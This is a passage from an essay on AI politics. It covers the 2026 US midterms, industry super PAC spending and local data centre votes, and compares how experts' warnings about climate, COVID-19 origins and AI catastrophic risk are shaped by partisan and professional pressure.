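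Both networks tried to avoid looking partisan. Leading the Future has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, and two former congressmen, one from each party, founded Public First. Some of the advertisements hardly mentioned AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one for a Texas Republican praised him as a "Trump conservative" who would promote investment in American technology. A voter would have learned more from it about which party to trust than about AI policy.

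The money also divided Democrats. Leading the Future's Democratic committee intervened in 15 of the party's primaries, according to The New Republic. In the most expensive, it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, while Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost in June, and the industry's money may have contributed. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on data centres, and Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported.

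Later in the year the money became something of a liability. OpenAI employees protested after the Bores race, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. The network's only named Democratic donor said in October that he wouldn't give again. According to HR NEWS's account of an analysis by The Intercept, the two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules.

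### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and some of them had campaigned against AI companies. Sherrod Brown took an Ohio Senate seat from a Republican he called "the face of data centers", according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, who wanted an immediate moratorium on data centres, unseated the Republican governor of Texas. President Trump had said that communities that reject data centres would end up "backwards and poor". Many voters therefore heard opposing messages about data centres from the president and the Democrats on their ballot.

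How much AI influenced the result is a separate question. In a national exit poll, almost 80,000 voters said how important five issues were to their vote, according to Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026).

| Issue | Called it a crucial or major factor |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| Iran war | 74% |
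| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centres | 56% |

The 56% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because voters could call every issue a major factor. In an October poll, less than 1% of respondents named AI and data centres as the single most important issue, according to the Cato Institute. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump, driven largely by frustration with the economy. Democrats also won seats in places where AI was hardly mentioned.

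The question in the table also combines AI with data centres, and people dislike data centres for reasons that have little to do with AI. Ohio residents told WVXU that they were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water (*Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026).

Local votes on data centres were much more one-sided than the elections to Congress. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 local measures in ten states, and voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a full-year count in which 46 of 47 results favoured greater limits. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

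These places aren't representative of the country. Twenty-one of the measures that passed were in Ohio, where a statewide coalition had helped more than a dozen communities draft them. Communities that welcome data centres have no reason to vote on banning them. Many of the measures were also mild. Some applied only to facilities that use more than 25 megawatts, and others lasted only 180 days.

Still, opposition to data centres clearly crosses party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters in exit polls opposed a data centre in their area, yet they mostly voted Republican. Other issues mattered more to most of these voters. A Republican can therefore share the Democrats' view of data centres without voting Democratic, much as some Republicans worry about climate change.

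None of this shows that voters acted on a fear of catastrophe. By Election Day, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but they could have meant lost jobs, harm to children or fake videos. Even the Center for AI Safety, which works to reduce catastrophic risks, says it is hard to judge how much those risks affected anyone's vote. Its newsletter, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, adds that local bans on construction would mostly move it elsewhere. A voter mainly worried about humans losing control of AI would have found little on the ballot that addressed it.

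To find out which concerns about AI change votes, an exit poll would need to ask separately about electricity bills, jobs, children and loss of control, and then which of these changed the person's vote. It would also help to compare districts where candidates campaigned on catastrophic risk with similar districts where they didn't.

### Whether partisan champions help or hurt

Some people who work on AI safety worry that it will become a Democratic cause. They think that if Sanders and other progressives lead the campaign for strict rules, Republicans will oppose those rules out of party loyalty, and perhaps dismiss the danger too. They would rather use neutral experts, present AI safety as a technical problem and keep it out of existing political fights. Jacobson and colleagues' findings support some of this approach, since bills on transparency did better than bills on racial bias.

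Republican support will matter in the new Congress. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat supported one, it would need four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, it would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

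The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, thinks the worry about polarization is misplaced. He agrees that it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety, but he argues that a cause as popular and prominent as regulating AI companies gains from partisan support. Trump backed down on tariffs and on his immigration operation in Minneapolis under fierce partisan criticism, which hurt him because the policies were unpopular. Attacks on Joe Biden's border policy didn't make him want a looser one. And when Sanders criticised a surveillance camera company, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed with him.

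These examples show that politicians gave way under pressure, not that voters kept an open mind. Trump could abandon a tariff while his supporters still liked it. He may also have had other reasons to back down, since he paused many of his tariffs in April 2025 after financial markets fell. On AI, concern about the markets may instead lead him to resist pressure. Lovely himself says it will be extremely hard to get Trump to do something he thinks is bad for the stock market.

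The history of climate change counts against Lovely's argument. Concern about warming was equally common in both parties in 1989, so its popularity didn't keep it from becoming partisan. Merkley and Stecula's evidence of a Republican backlash also suggests that partisan champions can do harm, although the dates only partly fit that explanation. Climate change never mattered enough to most voters for them to punish a politician who ignored it, as Lovely could reply, but AI doesn't yet matter that much to them either. In a recent Gallup poll cited by the Cato Institute, voters ranked AI and data centres tenth out of 11 issues, and climate change last.

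Partisan victories can also be fragile. Democrats passed a large climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes, and Republicans repealed much of it in 2025 once they controlled Congress and the presidency.

The evidence on vaccines is mixed. The quiet introduction of the hepatitis B vaccine caused less conflict than Merck's campaign for the HPV vaccine, but this approach depends on people not paying much attention, and AI already gets too much attention for it to work. In the COVID-19 vaccine experiment with unvaccinated Republicans, endorsements from Democrats did little harm and endorsements from Republicans did more good, though Biden's promotion of the vaccine may have done its harm before the experiment began.

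Data centres are the best evidence for Lovely's view. Republican opposition to local ones grew in 2026 while Democrats were campaigning against them, and some Republican leaders then moved in the same direction. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had welcomed the investment, froze new grid connections for data centres in August. Ten days after the midterms, Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Hawley was urging Senate Republicans to pass a moratorium before they lost their majority. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a prominent progressive, had already proposed one in the House, but her support didn't lead Republican opponents of data centres to abandon their position.

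This may not apply to catastrophic risk. People can check a claim about data centres against their own electricity bill, so they don't need a politician to tell them whether there is a problem. They can't check whether AI might escape human control in the same way, so they could rely more on their party's position. A Democrat who campaigns against data centres may therefore put off few Republicans, but could put off more by campaigning on human extinction.

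Lovely wants more money and support for right-wing groups that take AI risk seriously, and people on the other side of the debate, who fear polarisation, also want Republicans to speak about it. The vaccine experiment suggests that this is the more promising approach. Some Republicans, such as Hawley and Bannon, already warn about AI risk, but in 2026 the most powerful person in their party was calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

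## Experts: whether political pressure changes who gives warnings

Politicians and journalists depend on experts for most of what they know about a new danger. If experts speak up or keep quiet to win approval, they may mislead the public before any party has taken a side. The approval could come from a party, but colleagues, employers and funders usually matter more to an expert's career.

### Climate scientists and the fear of seeming alarmist

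Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists, whom sceptics often accuse of exaggerating, more often understate the danger. They reviewed studies that compared later measurements with forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research. In 2001 the IPCC forecast that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperatures mostly rose about as much as forecast, though the IPCC's first report had predicted more warming than occurred.

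Brysse and colleagues think scientists are more afraid of raising a false alarm than of missing a real danger, whereas scientists who were afraid only of being wrong should err in both directions. In February 1992, for example, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A large hole opened over the Arctic in 2011.

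Two scientists told Brysse's team that IPCC authors had held back. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that the outcomes scientists thought most likely were often worse than those in the report. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought authors had become more cautious after industry vilified Ben Santer, the lead author of a 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity.

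Brysse and colleagues mainly blame professional culture, rather than politics, for scientists' caution. Scientists value restraint and see drama as a sign of poor judgment. IPCC authors come from all over the world, while the fiercest political attacks were on Americans. Geologists were similarly slow to accept that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, although no party or industry cared about the answer. Political attacks also push scientists toward restraint, so it is hard to tell how much the attacks and the culture each contribute.

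In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt called this evidence "weak tea". He thinks the examples show that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe. One of Brysse's main cases fits that reading. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. This range left out any future acceleration in the ice sheets' flow, because the IPCC's models couldn't simulate it reliably. Several of the scientists who wrote the report said this was the best judgment possible at the time.

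Schmidt also pointed out that some scientists are happy to make dramatic predictions. A few had extended a curve to forecast that Arctic sea ice would soon disappear. He had criticised them because their claims had no physical basis, not because he feared drama. A scientist who commented on the article as "stefan" replied that such people are exceptions, since anyone who makes a bold prediction risks ridicule, public attacks and a loss of credibility. Schmidt acknowledged that the theory is hard to disprove, because reticent scientists won't admit to being reticent.

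### Sceptics' language in climate research

Attacks may also influence which questions scientists study. In *Seepage*, Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) argue that climate scientists adopted some of their opponents' ideas and language even while rebutting them. They suggest that scientists may play down a threat to avoid being stereotyped as alarmists, or may misperceive the norm among their colleagues, thinking they share the sceptics' doubts because those doubts get so much publicity. Naomi Oreskes also worked on Brysse's paper, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

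Their main example is the supposed pause in global warming, a slowdown that sceptics often dated from 1998, an unusually hot year. In *Seepage*, his summary of the paper on Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky writes that the slowdown led to numerous articles and special issues of journals, while an earlier period of unusually fast warming had led to no similar effort.

Richard Betts of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, disagreed. He wrote that short-term variations "did receive a lot of attention in the 1990s", according to HotWhopper (2015), a blog hostile to him. He added that the fast warming after 1992 was obviously due to the cooling effect of a volcanic eruption wearing off. Lewandowsky replied in *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”* that his team had meant the whole period from 1992 to 2007, and that the volcano couldn't fully explain the warming over that period.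 He also quoted papers that had opened by presenting the slowdown as a puzzle.

Lewandowsky agreed with Betts that governments had become more interested in forecasts for the next decade. That interest could explain much of the extra research without any influence from sceptics. Every paper on the slowdown also concluded that greenhouse warming was continuing, so sceptics at most changed what scientists studied and how they described it.

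Some direct testimony suggests that attacks make scientists more guarded in public. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University told Lewandowsky that he probably waters down his statements because people have attacked him for earlier ones. Lewandowsky said in Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science* that scientists commonly receive hate mail and that critics complain to their employers. But nobody has measured how common this self-censorship is, and scientists who feel silenced are more likely to respond to a paper about being silenced.

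### The origin of COVID-19

Scientists have said more openly that politics kept their colleagues quiet about the origin of COVID-19. The virus may have passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or it may have escaped from a laboratory. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, the leading centre for research on bat viruses of this kind, is about eight miles from where the early cases appeared.

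In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* that condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin", as quoted in The Washington Post's *Scientists battle over the ultimate origin story*. One of the signatories had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to MIT Technology Review's *They called it a conspiracy theory* (2021). In March 2020, five virologists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they didn't think any laboratory scenario was plausible.

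Some of those five had been less sure in private. Messages that a House of Representatives subcommittee published in 2023 show that at the start of February 2020, Kristian Andersen thought an accidental escape was likely. His co-author Andrew Rambaut worried about the uproar if anyone serious accused China of even an accident. The scientists say that further evidence, including similar viruses in pangolins, changed their minds, and scientists are supposed to change their minds in response to evidence. The messages do show that they were thinking about politics, but it was international politics.

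Fear of being associated with Donald Trump can't explain either publication, because he didn't publicly endorse the laboratory hypothesis until the end of April 2020. Senator Tom Cotton had raised it earlier, but the idea didn't originate with American politicians. Alina Chan, a researcher at the Broad Institute, told New England Public Media (2024) that scientists in Wuhan had pointed to the city's laboratories as a possible source.

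Chan became the best-known scientist to take the hypothesis seriously. On May 2, 2020, two days after Trump's endorsement, she and two colleagues posted a paper arguing that the virus was already well adapted to humans when doctors first detected it. One possible reason, they wrote, was that it had adapted while someone was studying it in a laboratory. A year later she told NBC News that in 2020 it had been "scarier to be associated with Trump and to become a tool for racists", so people hadn't wanted to call for an investigation. She was describing other people, since she had spoken up herself. The Washington Times, which reported the remark, corrected an early version of its article that said she had admitted to keeping quiet.

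Others have given similar accounts. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Washington Post that many scientists had hesitated to seem open to the idea of a lab leak because they didn't want to align themselves with a theory so closely linked to Trump. Jamie Metzl of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said in InSight+ (2021) that voicing suspicions could have been career suicide. These accounts date from after Trump left office, but they aren't just hindsight, because Boston magazine's *Could COVID-19 Have Escaped from a Lab?* (September 2020) was already calling the hypothesis a "third rail".

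Trump may have changed what scientists believed as well as what they said. Chan told The Disinformation Chronicle that Trump's endorsement alone had influenced what many people who disliked him assumed about the virus's origin. Those people would be rejecting an idea because a political opponent had endorsed it, whereas a scientist who keeps quiet to avoid being associated with Trump is responding to social disapproval. Neither Chan nor Relman could easily tell which was affecting their colleagues, because scientists may say nothing whether they privately take a hypothesis seriously or have dismissed it.

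There were also reasons to keep quiet, or to keep away from Chan, that had little to do with Trump:

- A virologist told MIT Technology Review that it didn't pay to "take on the big guys", meaning senior scientists in the field.
- Jonathan Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Davis, read Chan's paper carefully and thought its inferences were wrong.
- Chan had accused unnamed scientists and editors of hiding problems with their data and so "playing a hand in the death of millions". She later deleted the post.
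- The website Science-Based Medicine complained that it could no longer find advocates of the hypothesis, Chan included, who didn't mix it with conspiracy theories.

People on both sides of the dispute faced abuse. Chan received messages calling her a "race traitor". Stanley Perlman, a virologist who had signed the *Lancet* statement, received an email addressing him as "Dr. Frankenstein". In Nature's *Divisive COVID 'lab leak' debate prompts dire warnings from researchers* (2021), some scientists said the allegations against the Wuhan laboratory were fuelling online bullying. If hostility silences experts, it may have silenced some who could have defended a natural origin.

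In May 2021, four months after Trump left office, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both hypotheses remained viable and called for a proper investigation. Chan and Relman were among them, so neither is a neutral witness to how the subject became taboo. The mood had changed more than the evidence. Chan agreed at the time that neither side had decisive evidence, according to KFF Health News. But 17 months of searching had not turned up an infected animal, and Perlman, who didn't sign the letter, said that this was a reason to consider the laboratory hypothesis again. The change of president therefore doesn't fully explain the change in tone.

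Knowing where the virus came from wouldn't show whether politics kept scientists quiet, because colleagues can have good or bad reasons for dismissing a hypothesis whether or not it is true. Official assessments haven't settled the origin. In August 2021, four American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin with low confidence, while the FBI favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence. The Department of Energy and, in January 2025, the CIA later favoured an accident too, both with low confidence. A World Health Organization panel concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory origin without data China had withheld.

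One signer of the *Science* letter, the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, later published some of the strongest evidence that the pandemic began at the market, so evidently he had not signed out of commitment to the laboratory-leak theory. In Pulitzer Center's *The COVID ‘Lab Leak’ Theory Isn't Just a Rightwing Conspiracy*, the journalist Jane Qiu argues that scientists didn't help themselves by shutting down legitimate inquiry. That could be true even if Worobey is right about the market.

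A survey published in 2024 gives some idea of what experts think when they don't have to sign their names. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists. On average, they put the chance of a natural origin at 77% and of a research accident at 21%. Most of them leaned the same way as the *Lancet* signers, but a 21% chance is too high to dismiss as a conspiracy theory. The survey came four years later, so it can't show what they would have said privately in 2020.

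### Open letters during the pandemic

Experts can also lose an audience by seeming to take a side. In June 2020, more than 1,200 health professionals and others signed an open letter about the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. They supported the protests as vital to public health, recommended masks and distancing, and said their support did not extend to protests against stay-at-home orders. The signers could argue that racism kills people too, but someone who had missed a parent's funeral because of COVID-19 restrictions might well conclude that the experts judged gatherings by their political cause.

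The economist Dhaval Dave and colleagues found no sign that the protests had raised case numbers, partly because other residents stayed at home more, so the experts who signed the letter may not have misjudged the risk. But the letter showed that public health experts' advice could coincide with one party's sympathies, and Republicans' ratings of those experts fell steeply over the next year and a half.

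In October 2020, three professors at Stanford, Oxford and Harvard published the Great Barrington Declaration with the support of a libertarian think tank. They wanted governments to protect old and frail people while everyone else returned to normal life and built up immunity. Other scientists replied in *The Lancet* that nobody knew how to isolate so many vulnerable people, and that uncontrolled spread would also harm the young. Francis Collins, who led the National Institutes of Health, called the three professors "fringe epidemiologists" in an email and asked for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal.

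NIH is the world's largest public funder of medical research, so a young scientist who knew what Collins thought would have had a reason not to sign. But his email didn't become public until late 2021, and the critics had serious scientific objections. The authors also received approval from Trump's administration. They met his health secretary the day after they published the declaration, and in 2025 one of them, Jay Bhattacharya, became the director of NIH under Trump. Approval from one side can make up for condemnation by the other, as Kuran and Sunstein expected.

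People who see scientists as political tend to worry less about the dangers scientists describe. McLaughlin, Mewhirter and Sanders (2021), in *The belief that politics drive scientific research*, surveyed 12,037 American adults in August and September 2020. Participants rated how safe they would feel during activities such as shopping and eating in a restaurant, and the researchers converted the answers into a score for perceived risk from 0 to 10. People who completely agreed that political motives drive a lot of research scored 4.74, compared with 6.16 for people who completely disagreed, after controls for party, approval of Trump and many other factors. The cause could run the other way, since someone who already thinks COVID-19 is mild may conclude that scientists have a political motive for saying otherwise.

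An experiment by Floyd Zhang, *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), avoided that problem. The journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in October 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang surveyed more than 4,000 Americans, telling some about the endorsement and the others something unrelated. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less, and fewer of them accepted Zhang's offer to see its articles on vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters hardly changed their views of *Nature*, and the endorsement had little effect on opinions of the candidates.

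The refused articles suggest that participants did distrust the journal and weren't just using their survey answers to express disapproval, though turning down an article is also an easy way to express it. *Nature*'s editors responded that silence would sometimes be worse. Zhang's experiment can't settle that, since it measured trust in the journal and not the consequences of an election. It does show that scientists who signal support for a party can make their later warnings easier to dismiss.

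### Why AI researchers disagree

Careers and money divide AI researchers more visibly than political parties do. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes many perspectives rather than two opposing sides. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, often called "p(doom)", range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

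*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their beliefs and their familiarity with certain ideas from AI safety research. Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool people can control and switch off, and thought the risk of catastrophe had been overstated. The other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

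| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

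Safety researchers stood out, but academics and people in industry gave answers similar to each other's. If employers' interests explained the disagreement, we would expect those two groups to differ widely, because academics don't usually depend on selling AI. People in industry were also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

These averages are very uncertain. The published percentages imply that Field surveyed at most about ten safety researchers, and most of them came from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. Only about 10% of recipients answered the survey. The survey collected no personal information, so it can't show whether experts' views on AI follow their party.

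Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. One idea in the survey was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risk of catastrophe was overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity could account for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

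Worried people may also learn the terms because they are worried. Someone who thinks a takeover by AI is science fiction has little reason to read about it. Some of the terms come from a small community of safety researchers, so knowing them may be a sign of belonging to it. Field had everyone read a short article, usually a warning about AI or other technology, and opinions barely changed. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason some people aren't worried, the warnings might have persuaded more of them, although a five-minute reading is a weak test.

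Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of experts with the public suggests that self-selection affects expert opinion on AI. Of 1,013 AI experts surveyed, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. People who expect a technology to do good are more likely to spend their careers on it. But experts also know more about the technology, so the gap doesn't show that they are biased. Employers may also influence experts' views. About 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with about 40% of those at private companies. That gap could also arise because people who distrust the companies choose not to work for them.

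### What a signature shows

An open letter is a poor guide to what its signers believe. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and more than 30,000 people signed it. The public took the letter as a warning of doom, but when the MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed some of the early signers that year, relatively few were mainly worried about human extinction. Many were more concerned about how fast the companies were racing each other, and few expected the pause to happen.

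Employees have more to lose by signing a public warning than outsiders do. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that could cost them their shares in the company if they criticised it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking for protection for people who raise concerns. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This small sample suggests that fear of losing a job or money keeps some experts from warning openly, but that fear has no obvious connection to political parties.

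In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing such a letter was probably safer than in 2024, because a company can punish four people more easily than several hundred. A list of signatures can also grow without anyone becoming more worried, through a reputational cascade in which each signature adds to the social pressure to sign. Some employees who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter but feared their managers, while others may have disagreed or never seen it.

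### Doomers and accelerationists

Field gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of how tribal the argument about AI has become. A doomer supposedly thinks AI will destroy humanity, and an accelerationist wants to develop it as fast as possible. Neither word fits a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and considers that far too high a risk. That researcher has a reason to avoid talking about catastrophe if colleagues hear any mention of it as doomerism, and to leave out the benefits of AI if friends in AI safety hear any mention of them as accelerationism.

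Being called a doomer may hurt someone at a start-up that is raising money, but among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate of the risk can be a sign of seriousness. Some technology investors and programmers have proudly added "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, to their names on social media. Climate scientists mostly faced pressure to be less dramatic. Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists or the left had criticised scientists for not being dramatic enough in the way that the right criticised NASA. AI researchers can expect both kinds of criticism, which might cancel out across the whole field while pushing individuals towards the extremes.

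So far, labels such as "doomer" have divided professional circles more than political parties. That could change if Republicans start using "doomer" to mean a Democrat, and the attacks on safety advocates in September 2026 were a step in that direction. AI researchers who wanted to influence a Republican government would then have a reason to keep quiet about catastrophe, because warning of it could make them look like Democrats. Scientists who didn't want to be associated with Trump in 2020 had the same kind of reason to keep quiet about the possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

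### Comparing anonymous and signed answers

Experts could disagree in public for at least three reasons other than political pressure. They may read uncertain evidence differently, their employers may reward certain opinions, or people with different opinions may have gone into different jobs. An employer's influence is also social pressure, but it need not involve a political party.

The surveys of AI researchers can't separate these explanations because they record what experts say in only one setting. According to Field, roughly 40% of the machine learning researchers in an earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Nobody knows how many of them would give that estimate under their own names.

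To find out, researchers could ask the same experts the same question twice, once anonymously and once for publication under their names. The two requests should be some months apart and in random order, so that people don't just repeat their first answer. Suppose 40% of company researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10% anonymously, but only 20% do so under their own names, while academics give the same answers both times. This would suggest that the pressure comes from employers. If academics' answers changed just as much, the pressure would more likely come from colleagues or the public. If nobody's answers changed, the disagreement would be sincere, though it could still be due to self-selection.

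To test for party pressure, the researchers would also need to tell some experts, chosen at random, that Democratic politicians would quote their signed answers, and tell others that Republican politicians would. But experts who already worry about their reputations may not trust a promise of anonymity, and those with the most to lose may refuse to sign anything. The researchers should therefore also count refusals, because the test is meant to find experts who will answer in private but not in public.
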